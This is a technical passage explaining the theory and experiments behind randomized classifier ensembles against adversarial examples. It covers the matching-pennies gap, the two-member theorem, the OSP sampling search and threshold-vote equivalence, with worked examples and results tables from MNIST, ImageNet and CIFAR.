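Each round requires solving the problem an attacker faces against a randomized ensemble, with the current weights in place of the sampling probabilities. Perdomo and Singer solve it exactly for linear members. With k labels and n members there are kⁿ combinations of answers, so five members and three labels give 243. The inputs that produce any one combination form a convex region. The attacker computes the shortest perturbation into each region, discards those over the budget and keeps the one with the highest error. For a fixed number of members, the computation time grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

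Perdomo and Singer also report that the problem is NP-hard when the number of members can grow, even for linear members with two labels. Their proof concerns a slightly different task, finding a perturbation whose expected error equals a given number B exactly. They show that this is as hard as the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total. Each number becomes the sampling probability of one member, and each member looks at only one coordinate of the input, so the attacker can fool any subset of members. But the attacker can then also reach the highest error trivially, by fooling every member at once, so the proof does not itself show that maximizing the error is hard.

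For larger sets and for neural networks, the attacker can replace the error with a weighted sum of losses, each of which is zero once its member is fooled, and minimize the sum by projected gradient descent. If the members are linear, a long enough search gets arbitrarily close to the minimum of this sum. A perturbation that reaches the minimum fools every member whenever some allowed perturbation can. At matching-pennies points, where no allowed perturbation fools all the vulnerable members at once, minimizing the sum isn't guaranteed to fool the set of members with the largest total weight.

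The experiments ran the attacks on 100 images from each of two datasets, MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and ImageNet. The MNIST test used five linear classifiers for the digits 0, 1 and 2, each trained with a random 75% of the pixels blanked out so that their boundaries would differ. The ImageNet test used five ordinary pretrained networks. The table gives the accuracy left after each attack, first averaged over the five members and then for whichever member did best on each image.

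| Attack | MNIST, mean | MNIST, best member | ImageNet, mean | ImageNet, best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack made on one member | 80% | 100% | 70.2% | 99% |
| Attack on the averaged ensemble | 31.4% | 55% | 26.2% | 55% |
| One perturbation aimed at all members | 12% | 30% | 16.2% | 36% |
| Mixture of perturbations, gradient search | 34.6% | 52% | 15.1% | 24.2% |
| Mixture of perturbations, exact search | 13.4% | 16.8% | – | – |

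If a randomized ensemble samples its members with equal probability, its accuracy is the mean of their accuracies. Attacking the averaged ensemble instead of the members overestimates this accuracy by 10 points on ImageNet and 19 points on MNIST. Perdomo and Singer give two reasons. A member that the perturbation already fools still contributes to the gradient of the average, which pulls the search in a direction that no longer helps. The attack also stops once the averaged ensemble misclassifies the input, even if most members still classify it correctly.

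Randomizing over perturbations helped the attacker against a learner who can respond, as the theory predicts. On MNIST, where the search was exact, it lowered the best member's accuracy from 30% to 16.8% and slightly raised the mean accuracy across members. On ImageNet it lowered the mean as well, from 16.2% to 15.1%. When members are sampled with equal probability, no mixture of perturbations can beat the best single one, so the gradient search must have missed some perturbations that fool more members. The gradient search also fell far short of the exact search on MNIST.

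A random draw also gave ordinary networks little protection in the ImageNet test. A single perturbation left the best member correct on only 36 images, so it fooled all five networks on the other 64. The result might differ for adversarially trained members, which this test did not include.

### Proving that no randomized attack succeeds

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, developed a method to prove that no attack within the budget reaches a given error rate. Their attacker also moves first, choosing at random among several attacks, each of which assigns a perturbation to every image in a small dataset. The ensemble then uses the member that makes the fewest errors on average and, unlike the learner in Perdomo and Singer's game, must use that same member for the whole dataset. Gross and colleagues call this a grey-box setting because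 the attacker knows the members but not how the ensemble will choose among them.

Their verifier turns the networks, the budget and a target error rate t into a set of constraints for a general-purpose solver. The solver either finds a randomized attack that makes every member err at a rate of at least t, or proves that the constraints have no solution. Because moving first is no disadvantage, the highest error rate the attacker can force equals the lowest adversarial risk that any choice of sampling probabilities could achieve on those images. The defender must therefore keep the draw secret, but hiding the sampling probabilities has no advantage over publishing the best ones, at least against an attacker who can compute the optimal mixture.

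The solver needs a limit on how many attacks a mixture can contain. Gross and colleagues prove that (N + 1)ᴹ are enough for N images and M members, because two attacks that cause the same number of errors in each member are interchangeable. For four images and three members, that is 125 attacks. The theory of finite games shows that an optimal mixture never needs more attacks than there are members, so three would be enough in this example.

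They also prove that the verification problem is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, the common kind that replace negative values with zero. Their proof shows that even deciding whether one perturbation fools every member is hard. This question concerns the highest achievable error, which was trivial in Perdomo and Singer's construction. But the difficulty has a different source here, the shape of the networks' boundaries, and for linear members the same question is an easy convex problem.

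The experiments were therefore small. Gross and colleagues used two or three networks that each distinguished two classes, such as the digits 4 and 5 or two kinds of traffic sign, and at most four images, shrunk to between 6 by 6 and 10 by 10 pixels. Of 14 test problems, a solver for logical constraints finished four within two hours, while a solver for mixed-integer linear programs finished 13, each in at most two and a half minutes.

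Most of the ensembles that the verifier certified as robust had a target error rate of 1. Such a certificate rules out only an attack that makes every member misclassify every image, so an attack with an error rate of 75% could still exist. The certified budgets were also very small, at 0.1 or less in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels), while the attacks the solver found used budgets of 50 or more.

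Gross and colleagues computed the best attack on each of three members separately, then chose among these attacks at random. This gave an error rate of 0.33, as expected if each attack fooled only its own target. Searching over all three members together gave an error rate of 1 on the same problems. Perturbations that fooled every member existed, but the attacks on single members were not optimized to find them. Poor transfer between members is therefore weak evidence that a randomized ensemble is robust.

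## When random selection is more robust than the best single member

In matching pennies, where the attacker wins if the two coins match, a defender who tosses a fair coin loses only half the games, whatever the attacker plays. Any bias in the toss helps an attacker who knows about it. If heads comes up 60% of the time, the attacker can win 60% of the games by always playing heads.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues apply the same reasoning to matching-pennies points, where the attacker has to guess which member the system will draw. If the system draws either of two members with equal probability, it errs half the time at such a point. With M equally likely members that all need different perturbations, the error rate falls to 1/M.

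The ensemble also does worse than its best member on other inputs, because it sometimes draws a weaker member where the best one would have answered correctly. It is more robust overall only if the gain outweighs this loss.

### The matching-pennies gap

Two quantities describe an input x with correct label y. V(x, y) is the total sampling probability of all members that the attacker can fool, using a different perturbation for each if necessary. S(x, y) is the largest total sampling probability of members that a single perturbation can fool. The matching-pennies gap is the difference:

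gap(x, y) = V(x, y) − S(x, y)

Take three members with sampling probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose one perturbation fools f₁ and f₃, another fools f₂, and no perturbation fools f₂ together with f₁ or f₃. Then V is 1, S is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the gap is 0.3. The gap is positive at matching-pennies points and zero everywhere else.

The gap leads directly to a formula for the ensemble's adversarial risk. The average of V over all inputs is the risk with a visible draw, Σᵢ αᵢηᵢ, where ηᵢ is the risk of member i alone. The average of S is the ensemble's adversarial risk, written η(α) for sampling probabilities α. Subtracting one average from the other gives the identity that Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove:

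η(α) = Σᵢ αᵢηᵢ − E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ gap(x, y) ]

The ensemble therefore has a lower risk than its best member exactly when

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ gap(x, y) ] > Σᵢ αᵢηᵢ − minᵢ ηᵢ

The right-hand side is the added risk from sometimes drawing a weaker member. If all members are equally robust, this added risk is zero, and any positive expected gap makes the ensemble more robust than its best member. If two equally likely members differ in risk by 4 percentage points, the added risk is 2 points, so the expected gap has to be larger than 2 points. If the expected gap is zero, the ensemble cannot be more robust than its best member.

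A similar condition holds outside classification. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) considers an opponent who knows an algorithm but not its random numbers and picks the worst input for it. Randomizing can help if several functions are equally good and no single input is bad for all of them. It has no advantage when the inputs come from a fixed distribution and only average performance matters.

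Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four points in a plane and an ℓ2 budget of 1. The point (0, 1) has label +1 and makes up half of the data. The points (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2) have label −1 and each make up one sixth. A classifier with a straight boundary has a risk of at least 1/2 if the attacker can fool it at (0, 1). If it is robust there, it can be robust at only one of the other three points, so its risk is at least 1/3.

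Their two members are mirror images with scores

f₁ = 0.825u₁ + 0.565u₂ + 0.537

f₂ = −0.825u₁ + 0.565u₂ + 0.537

Both members are robust at (0, 1). Each is robust at one of the upper points labelled −1 but misclassifies the other even without a perturbation. At (0, −2) the attacker can fool either member, but fooling both at once would require raising u₂ by 1.05, which is over the budget. Each member's risk is therefore 1/3. With equal sampling, the gap is 1/2 at (0, −2) and zero elsewhere, so the expected gap is 1/12 and the ensemble's risk is 1/4. Because the members are equally robust, any nonzero sampling probabilities reduce the risk below 1/3.

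### From complete protection to none

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with the largest possible gain, using infinitely many linear classifiers. The only input is at the origin, and each classifier's boundary is exactly ε away in a different direction. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the input by ε straight towards its boundary, so each classifier alone has a risk of 1. But each boundary touches the ball of allowed perturbations at only one point, and no two touch it at the same point. If the system draws a direction at random from a continuous distribution, any given perturbation has zero probability of fooling the classifier drawn, so the mixture has a risk of 0.

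With M of these classifiers, drawn with equal probability, the risk is 1/M. The gain remains when the boundaries cut into the ball instead of just touching it. If the attacker's budget grows by 10% and the directions are uniformly distributed, one perturbation can fool 13.7% of the classifiers in two dimensions and 4.5% in three. The important condition is that the members' weak directions differ.

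Parallel boundaries bring no gain. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, f₁ outputs 1 between −1 and 1, and f₂ outputs 1 between −2 and 2. With a budget of 2, an attacker can fool both members at the input 2.5, whose correct label is 0, by moving it to 0.5. Any move that takes this input into the smaller region also takes it into the larger one. For an input labelled 1, any move out of the larger region also leaves the smaller one. So the gap is zero at every input, and the ensemble's risk is the weighted average of its members' risks. The same is true of any two-label classifiers whose regions are nested, such as copies of one network that apply different thresholds to the same score.

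Independently trained networks seem closer to the parallel case. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The networks' robust accuracies lay between 41.9 and 42.3%, averaging 42.1%. Choosing among them with equal probability gave 45.8%. By the identity, the expected gap was about 3.7 percentage points, compared with an average risk of 57.9%. The real gap may be even smaller, because any perturbations that the attack on the ensemble missed would make the estimate too high. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute the difficulty of producing many matching-pennies points to the transfer of adversarial perturbations between networks.

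### The two-member theorem

With two members, the best sampling probabilities follow from a short calculation. Let s be the share of inputs where the attacker can fool either member, but only with different perturbations. Let t be the share where one perturbation fools both, and let v₁ and v₂ be the shares where the attacker can fool only f₁ or only f₂. The ensemble's risk is

η(α) = s · max(α₁, α₂) + t + v₁α₁ + v₂α₂

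and the members' own risks are η₁ = s + t + v₁ and η₂ = s + t + v₂. Now raise α₁ from 0 to 1, lowering α₂ to match. Until α₁ reaches one half, the risk changes at a rate of (η₁ − η₂) − s. After that, the rate is (η₁ − η₂) + s. If s is larger than the difference between the two risks, the risk first falls and then rises, with its lowest point at one half. Otherwise it never changes direction, and the lowest risk is at one end, where the system always uses the same member.

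This is the two-member theorem of Dbouk and Shanbhag. Randomizing improves on both members exactly when

s > |η₁ − η₂|

Equal sampling is then the only optimal choice, and it gives a risk of

½(η₁ + η₂ − s)

Suppose s is 0.3, t, v₁ and v₂ are 0.1 each, and neither member is vulnerable on the remaining 0.4. Both members have a risk of 0.5, so the condition holds, and equal sampling gives a risk of ½(0.5 + 0.5 − 0.3) = 0.35. If s is instead 0.1 and v₂ is 0.3, then η₁ is 0.3 and η₂ is 0.5, and their difference of 0.2 is larger than s. Equal sampling still gives a risk of 0.35, which is worse than the 0.3 from using f₁ alone.

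| Probability of drawing f₁ | Risk when s = 0.3 and v₂ = 0.1 | Risk when s = 0.1 and v₂ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 41% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% |

A slightly stronger member should not get a slightly higher probability, because both effects of shifting probability are proportional to the amount shifted. Starting from equal sampling, moving a probability of c from the weaker to the stronger member lowers the average risk by c · |η₁ − η₂|, but it also lowers the expected gap by c · s. So if any shift is worthwhile, the best choice is to use only the stronger member. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that Vorobeychik and Li found a similar result in 2014 for a different problem, in which an adversary tries to reverse-engineer a classifier by querying it.

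The theorem also means that a defender only has to estimate the risks of f₁, f₂ and their equal mixture and pick whichever has the lowest, without estimating s separately.

Two members can at best halve the risk. Both members are vulnerable on every input counted in s, so s can't exceed the smaller of η₁ and η₂. Substituting this limit into the formula shows that the ensemble's risk is at least half the larger of η₁ and η₂, unless using one member alone is better. A second member with more than twice the risk of the first therefore can't help, however different its weaknesses are.

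### Why risk is convex in the sampling probabilities

For larger ensembles, the same reasoning applies to more complicated shapes. The expected error from a perturbation, the total sampling probability of the members it fools, is linear in α. The attacker chooses the set of members with the largest total, so the risk at each input is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. Such a maximum is convex and piecewise linear, which means it consists of flat pieces that together form a bowl. Averaging over inputs preserves both properties. Dbouk and Shanbhag write the result as

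η(α) = Σₖ pₖ · max over u in Uₖ of (u₁α₁ + … + u_Mα_M)

Each perturbation has a list of zeros and ones that records which members it fools. Here Uₖ is a set of these lists, and pₖ is the share of inputs where the achievable lists are exactly those in Uₖ. For two members, this is the formula with s, t, v₁ and v₂.

The argument depends only on the labels the members give, so it applies to deep networks as well as linear classifiers. It also applies to any closed and bounded set of perturbations, including attacks that norm limits do not describe well, such as adversarial patches.

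Because of convexity, sampling probabilities that no small change can improve are the best overall. The pieces are also flat, so at least one optimal choice lies at a corner where pieces meet or at the edge of the allowed range, which leaves a finite list of candidates.

### Upper and lower bounds

Number the members from most to least robust, so that η₁ is the smallest risk and η_M the largest, and assume η₁ is above zero. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that for any sampling probabilities,

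min over k of (ηₖ / k) ≤ η(α) ≤ η_M

The upper bound is the worst-member guarantee mentioned earlier, and it follows from convexity. Any list of sampling probabilities is a weighted average of the M choices that always use a single member, so the ensemble's risk can't exceed the highest risk of any single member. If all members are about equally robust, drawing one at random can't be much less robust than always using the best one.

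The lower bound describes the best that any set of members with the same individual risks could achieve. The proof first assumes that no perturbation fools two members at once. At each input, the attacker's chance of success is then the largest sampling probability among the vulnerable members, which is no higher than the attacker's chance without this assumption.

The next step rearranges which inputs each member is vulnerable on, without changing its total risk. Suppose only f₁ is vulnerable on 10% of inputs and only f₂ on another 10%. Together they contribute 0.1α₁ + 0.1α₂ to the risk. If both were instead vulnerable on the same 10%, to different perturbations, they would contribute only 0.1 · max(α₁, α₂). Repeating this step makes the vulnerable inputs of each member a subset of those of the next weaker one. The risk is then

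h(α) = Σᵢ (ηᵢ − ηᵢ₋₁) · max over j ≥ i of αⱼ

with η₀ = 0. The final step minimizes h. This function is linear as long as the order of the sampling probabilities stays the same, so the minimum lies at a corner of one of these regions. At each corner, some group of k members shares the probability equally and the others get none. The best group of size k consists of the k most robust members and has a risk of ηₖ / k.

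For example, members with risks of 0.40, 0.50, 0.54 and 0.90 give ratios of 0.40, 0.25, 0.18 and 0.225. No random choice among these four can have a risk below 0.18. Reaching 0.18 would require choosing each of the first three with probability 1/3.

The lower bound can't be tightened using the individual risks alone, because Dbouk and Shanbhag construct members that reach it exactly. Each is fooled by a perturbation that fools no other member. Trained networks have a much higher risk than the bound. For the five ResNet-20 networks, the bound is 11.6% and the measured risk was 54.2%. Dbouk and Shanbhag interpret this gap as room for improvement, but it may also reflect similarities between networks trained for the same task, which the bound doesn't take into account.

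The bound also suggests how weak an additional member may be. Adding member m + 1 to the first m improves the ratio if ηₘ₊₁ / (m + 1) is below ηₘ / m. Dbouk and Shanbhag turn this into a rule of thumb:

ηₘ ≤ ηₘ₊₁ ≤ (1 + 1/m) · ηₘ

A second member may thus have up to twice the risk of the first, a third up to 1.5 times that of the second, and a fifth up to 1.25 times that of the fourth. Only the limit for the second member is necessary. If the first member has a risk of η₁ and all the others have a risk of 1, the lower bound becomes the smaller of η₁ and 1/M. The ensemble then needs at least 1/η₁ members to improve on the first. Boosted adversarial training, the method from *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, did not meet this requirement.

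A new member can satisfy the rule without helping. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested five MobileNetV1 networks from MRBoost, a method for training deterministic ensembles. The fourth had a risk of 60.6% and the fifth 66.6%, well below the rule's limit of 75.8%. But choosing among all five with equal probability gave a robust accuracy of 48.05%, and leaving out the fifth raised it to 48.91%. In the identity, leaving it out lowered the members' average risk by 1.9 points and the expected gap by only 1.1.

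### Candidate lists for two and three members

With two members, there are three candidates for the best sampling probabilities: always f₁, always f₂, or an equal draw. With three members, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that one of ten candidates is always optimal:

| Kind of choice | Sampling probabilities, in any order | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One member only | 1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Two members equally | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 3 |
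| One member favoured | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 3 |
| All members equally | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |

The uneven choice comes from inputs where one perturbation fools f₂ and f₃ together and another fools f₁ alone. The error there is the larger of α₁ and α₂ + α₃, which is smallest when α₁ is one half. Suppose half of all inputs are of this kind, and on the other half f₁ is robust while f₂ and f₃ each need a different perturbation. The risk is then

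½ · max(α₁, α₂ + α₃) + ½ · max(α₂, α₃)

With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the ensemble's risk is 0.375. Choosing each of the three with equal probability gives 0.5, the same as f₁ alone. So f₂ and f₃ can make the ensemble more robust even though each has a risk of 1 on its own. For each of the ten candidates, Dbouk and Shanbhag give a mix of inputs where it beats the other nine, so none can be dropped from the list.

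### The subgradient search (OSP)

The number of candidates grows too quickly to check them all in larger ensembles. Dbouk and Shanbhag instead use an iterative search, which they call the optimal sampling probability (OSP) algorithm. It takes a fixed set of members, a set of training images and an attack, and usually starts from equal probabilities. Each round has four steps:

1. Attack every training image, using the current sampling probabilities.
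2. For each member i, compute gᵢ, the share of images on which the attack fooled it.
3. Compute the current risk, Σᵢ αᵢgᵢ, and remember the probabilities if it is the lowest so far.
4. Subtract (a / t) · gᵢ from each αᵢ, where t is the number of the round and a is a constant, then move to the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to one.

The numbers gᵢ form a subgradient, a substitute for the gradient that also works at the corners of a piecewise linear function. They are the slopes of one of the flat pieces that meet at the current point. The search therefore shifts probability from members that the attacker fools often to the others.

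Suppose the search starts from equal sampling with a = 4 in the two-member example, where f₁ has a risk of 0.3 and f₂ a risk of 0.5. At matching-pennies points, the attacker does equally well targeting either member, so assume it targets f₁. The attack then fools f₁ on 30% of images and f₂ on 40%. The first update raises α₁ from 0.5 to 0.7, the second raises it to 0.8, and after the seventh the ensemble uses only f₁, which is optimal.

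OSP clearly improved an MRBoost ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in 100 classes. The networks had robust accuracies of 24.15, 22.28, 16.28 and 15.98%. Drawing them with equal probability gave 24.04%, slightly less than using the first network alone, so equal sampling is not a safe default when the members differ this much. With the probabilities from OSP, the ensemble reached 25.65%.

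*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* had already studied how to optimize the probabilities in 2021. It showed that when the set of classifiers is finite, the average worst-case loss over a training set is convex in these probabilities. It concluded that an optimal mixture exists and presented two algorithms for finding it.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the risk found by OSP approaches the minimum on the training images as the number of rounds grows, but the guarantee improves very slowly because the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t. With five members, equal starting probabilities and the most favourable value of a, guaranteeing a risk within 10 percentage points of the minimum takes about 77 billion rounds. The multiplicative-weights method that Perdomo and Singer use takes 644 rounds to guarantee the same precision on a single input, and the same guarantee holds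 for error averaged over a dataset. These are worst-case figures, and Dbouk and Shanbhag ran OSP for only ten rounds at a time during training.

Both methods also assume that the attack finds the worst perturbation for every image in every round. For neural networks, no practical attack can guarantee this. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) define a weaker requirement called consistency. If all members classify an image correctly and some allowed perturbation fools at least one of them, a consistent attack always finds a perturbation that fools at least one, though it may miss one that fools more. An inconsistent attack sometimes finds none, which makes the ensemble look more robust than it is.

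A weak attack can also lead the search to the wrong sampling probabilities. In the earlier example, the two members have risks of 0.3 and 0.5. If the system draws f₁ with probability 0.9, the true risk is 0.31, but a defender whose attack fails at every matching-pennies point when the ensemble uses both members would measure only 0.22. The same attack works properly against f₁ alone because it has only one target, so the defender would correctly measure 0.3. The defender would then choose the random draw, even though f₁ alone is more robust.

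## Whether a deterministic combination can do as well

An operator could combine all the members' answers by a fixed rule, or train a different deterministic classifier, instead of drawing one member at random. Published theorems seem to conflict on whether this can match a random draw. Under some, every deterministic classifier does worse than some randomized one, while under others an optimal deterministic classifier exists when there are two labels. The theorems rest on different assumptions about whether the attacker is penalized for attacking, which classifiers the defender may use and how many labels there are.

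### Equilibria with and without a price on attacks

In all of these theorems, attack and defence form a zero-sum game. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a pure equilibrium, the defender uses one classifier and the attacker uses one fixed attack. In a mixed equilibrium, both sides may choose at random.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, prove that no pure equilibrium exists when the attacker is penalized for its perturbations. They consider two labels, +1 and −1, and deterministic classifiers that take the sign of a continuous score. The attacker has the usual budget, but its payoff is the error rate minus a penalty. In one version the penalty is a fixed λ, between 0 and 1, for every input moved, and in the other it is λ times the distance of each move.

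Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the best classifier for unaltered data, h₁, answers +1 above zero and −1 below. An attacker penalized for every move will move only inputs that can cross the boundary. It shifts the +1 inputs between 0 and ε to below zero, and the −1 inputs between −ε and 0 to above it. After the attack, every input between 0 and ε has the label −1, and every input between −ε and 0 has the label +1. The defender's best reply, h₂, therefore reverses h₁'s answers within ε of zero. The attacker then does better with a different attack, and the two keep changing their strategies without end.

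This result depends on the attacker's penalty. Pinot and colleagues show that a pure equilibrium can exist without it, in an example where the inputs for each of the two labels follow a normal distribution on a line. Without the penalty, the attacker moves every input towards the boundary by the full budget, even when the move can't change the answer. The original boundary is still the best one for the shifted data, so neither side has a reason to change.

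By their second theorem, for any deterministic classifier h₁, a mixture of h₁ and h₂ gives the attacker a lower payoff than h₁ alone. With a fixed penalty per move, the probability of drawing h₁ must be above both λ and 1 − λ. The table shows the attacker's best payoff with a penalty of 0.2 and without one, for a mixture that draws h₁ with probability 0.9.

| Position of an input labelled +1 | h₁, price 0.2 | Mixture, price 0.2 | h₁, free attacks | Mixture, free attacks |
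|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and ε | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Between ε and 2ε | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The attacker can't fool h₁ on inputs in the second row, but it can fool h₂ by moving them below ε. That raises the error rate by 0.1 but incurs a penalty of 0.2, so an attacker subject to the penalty leaves them alone. Without the penalty, the mixture gains 0.1 on each input in the first row and loses 0.1 on each in the second, so it helps only if more inputs lie within ε of the boundary than between ε and 2ε from it. A good classifier usually has fewer inputs close to its boundary than further away, so this mixture would often do worse than h₁ against the attacker assumed in standard robustness tests.

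The theorem also compares each mixture only with the classifier it started from, so another deterministic classifier may beat both. Pinot and colleagues illustrate their idea with a drawing in which an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training prevents five of these attacks but allows four new ones, leaving seven. Under an equal mixture of the two classifiers, two of the original attacks always succeed, while the other six and three new ones succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5. The mixture therefore beats these two classifiers, but the example doesn't show that it beats every deterministic one.

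*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* removes the penalty and lets both sides randomize. Its main theorem is that the lowest risk the defender can guarantee equals the highest risk the attacker can force. This holds for any number of labels and any chosen set of classifiers, provided that the loss is bounded and meets a technical continuity condition. Neural networks with continuous activation functions satisfy this condition. An optimal randomized attack always exists, but an optimal mixture of classifiers may not. The defender can still get arbitrarily close to the lowest risk, so the theorem guarantees approximate equilibria. The best mixture is never worse than the best deterministic classifier in the set, but the theorem doesn't show that it is better.

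An example from the same paper shows how much depends on the chosen set. Half of the inputs are at 0 and have label −1. The other half have label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker's budget is 1. One member, f₁, predicts +1 only below −1/2, and the other, f₂, predicts +1 only above 1/2. The attacker can fool either member on every input, so each has a risk of 1. When each member is equally likely to run, the attacker has to guess which way to move the inputs at 0 and succeeds half the time. It can still move the outer inputs to 0, where both members predict −1, so the mixture's risk is 3/4.

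Randomizing helps if f₁ and f₂ are the only classifiers available, but a classifier that always answers −1 has a risk of 1/2, because it errs only on the outer inputs. No classifier can do better, since the attacker can move every input to 0, and half of the inputs have each label.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues set these results against proofs by Pydi and Jog, and by Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, that some deterministic classifier attains the lowest adversarial risk. Those proofs assume two labels, an attacker who pays nothing, and a defender who may use any measurable function, which covers practically every rule that anyone could write down. The conflict disappears once the assumptions are side by side:

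| Result | Labels | Attacker | Permitted classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pure equilibrium, and some mixture beats any given classifier | Two | Has a budget and pays for moves | Signs of continuous functions, and finite mixtures of them |
| Approximate mixed equilibria exist | Any number | Has a budget and may randomize | Any chosen set, and all mixtures of its classifiers |
| An optimal deterministic classifier exists | Two | Has a budget | All measurable functions |

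### The threshold-vote theorem

For two labels, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove a more direct result. Any randomized ensemble can be replaced by a vote among its members that is at least as robust. Call the labels 0 and 1, and let p(x) be the total sampling probability of the members that answer 1 at x. For a threshold t between 0 and 1, the threshold vote runs the members and answers 1 if p(x) > t, and 0 otherwise. If ηᵗ is the adversarial risk of this vote, the theorem says that

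η(α) = ∫₀¹ ηᵗ dt

So the risk of the random draw is the average risk of the threshold votes. The proof looks at one input at a time.

On an input x labelled 0, the randomized ensemble errs with probability p(x + δ), so the attacker raises p to the largest value the budget allows, H. The attacker can fool the vote with threshold t exactly when t is below H. A threshold picked uniformly between 0 and 1 is below H with probability H.

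For an input labelled 1, the attacker makes p as small as possible. If the smallest value is L, the randomized ensemble errs with probability 1 − L. The attacker can fool every vote whose threshold is at least L, and a threshold picked uniformly from [0, 1] is at least L with probability 1 − L.

At every input, the random draw's error therefore equals the share of thresholds at which the attacker can fool the vote. Averaging over inputs gives the formula. At least one of the numbers in an average is no larger than the average, so at least one vote has a risk no higher than η(α).

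Only finitely many of these votes differ, because p can take at most 2ᴹ values. With sampling probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six:

| Threshold | The vote answers 1 when | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Any member answers 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | f₁ or f₂ does | 0.1 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | f₁ does, or both f₂ and f₃ do | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | f₁ does, and so does f₂ or f₃ | 0.2 |
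| 0.7 to 0.8 | Both f₁ and f₂ do | 0.1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | All three do | 0.2 |

If all M members are equally likely to be chosen, there are M possible voting rules. Each outputs 1 when at least k members answer 1, with a different k from 1 to M, and the majority vote is one of these rules.

### Two members that the attacker can always fool separately

Suppose that two equally likely members classify every unaltered input correctly, that every input is a matching-pennies point, and that 70% of the inputs have label 1. Each member alone has a risk of 1, and the random draw has a risk of 0.5.

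The first of the two threshold votes answers 1 if either member does. The attacker cannot make both members answer 0 on an input labelled 1, so this vote is always correct on those inputs. On an input labelled 0, the attacker only needs to make one member answer 1, so the vote fails on those inputs and has a risk of 0.3. The second vote answers 1 only if both members do, so it fails on the inputs labelled 1 and has a risk of 0.7. The two risks average 0.5, as the theorem requires.

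A classifier that always outputs 1 would also have a risk of 0.3, but it would misclassify 30% of unaltered inputs, whereas the vote classifies them all correctly. If the two labels were equally common, both votes would have a risk of 0.5 and neither would improve on the random draw.

The better vote needs more computation than running one randomly chosen member. It can stop if the first member outputs 1, but otherwise it has to run the second. Some extra computation is unavoidable whenever random selection is more robust than every individual member, unless the vote is constant. Threshold votes never reverse a member's output, so a non-constant vote that depends on only one member is identical to that member and therefore less robust than random selection. Any other vote that matches random selection must depend on at least two members. The theorem covers robustness but not computation,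 so it doesn't show that a deterministic classifier can match random selection with only as much computation as one member.

The best vote can also differ from the usual rule of adding scores. The previous section described four points in a plane where no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an equal draw between two linear classifiers, f₁ and f₂, has a risk of 1/4. The possible combinations of the same two members give very different results:

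| Combination of f₁ and f₂ | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| Answer +1 if both do | 0 |
| Draw one at random | 1/4 |
| Add the scores | 1/3 |
| Answer +1 if either does | 1/2 |

No perturbation makes both members answer +1 at any of the three points labelled −1, and both members are robust at the point labelled +1. A classifier that answers +1 only when both members do is therefore robust at all four points. Adding the members' scores instead cancels the horizontal coordinate, and the resulting horizontal boundary misclassifies two of the points labelled −1.

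The theorem also settles the comparison in the drawing by Pinot and colleagues. If their average of 6.5 successful attacks is the true worst case, the two threshold votes must also average 6.5. Each vote either fails on a point or doesn't, so its total is a whole number, and one of the two must allow at most 6 successful attacks.

The same theorem applies to noise injection, although its formula may be only an inequality unless p is continuous. For a network with random noise added to its input, each threshold vote is a version of randomized smoothing that answers 1 when more than a fraction t of the noisy runs answer 1. Standard randomized smoothing sets t to one half. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that some threshold makes smoothing at least as robust as a single noisy run, though smoothing still needs many runs per answer.

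### Families of classifiers that gain nothing from randomizing

A threshold vote may not belong to the family of classifiers its members came from. For example, two linear classifiers have straight boundaries, but the region where both output 1 is usually a wedge. Randomizing over linear classifiers can therefore do better than every linear classifier without contradicting the theorem.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that randomizing brings no gain if the family is closed under union and intersection, meaning that for any two classifiers in the family, the rules "either answers 1" and "both answer 1" also belong to it. Every threshold vote, like each rule in the table of six votes, can be built from "and" and "or" alone, because changing a member's answer from 0 to 1 can only raise p. A closed family therefore contains all the threshold votes of its members, and one of those votes is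 at least as robust as any random draw.

The set of all measurable classifiers is closed in this sense. So is the set of classifiers on a line that output 1 above some cutoff, since combining two of them gives a classifier with the lower or the higher cutoff. The set of linear classifiers in two or more dimensions is not closed. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't form a closed set either, because a network that reproduces the vote of several others may need to be as large as all of them together.

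If two deterministic classifiers both have the lowest risk possible among all measurable functions, matching-pennies points between them must have probability zero. Otherwise, choosing between them with equal probability would give a still lower risk, which the theorem rules out. With two labels, randomizing can therefore help only if the defender is limited in which classifiers it can train.

### Three labels and a cycle of overlaps

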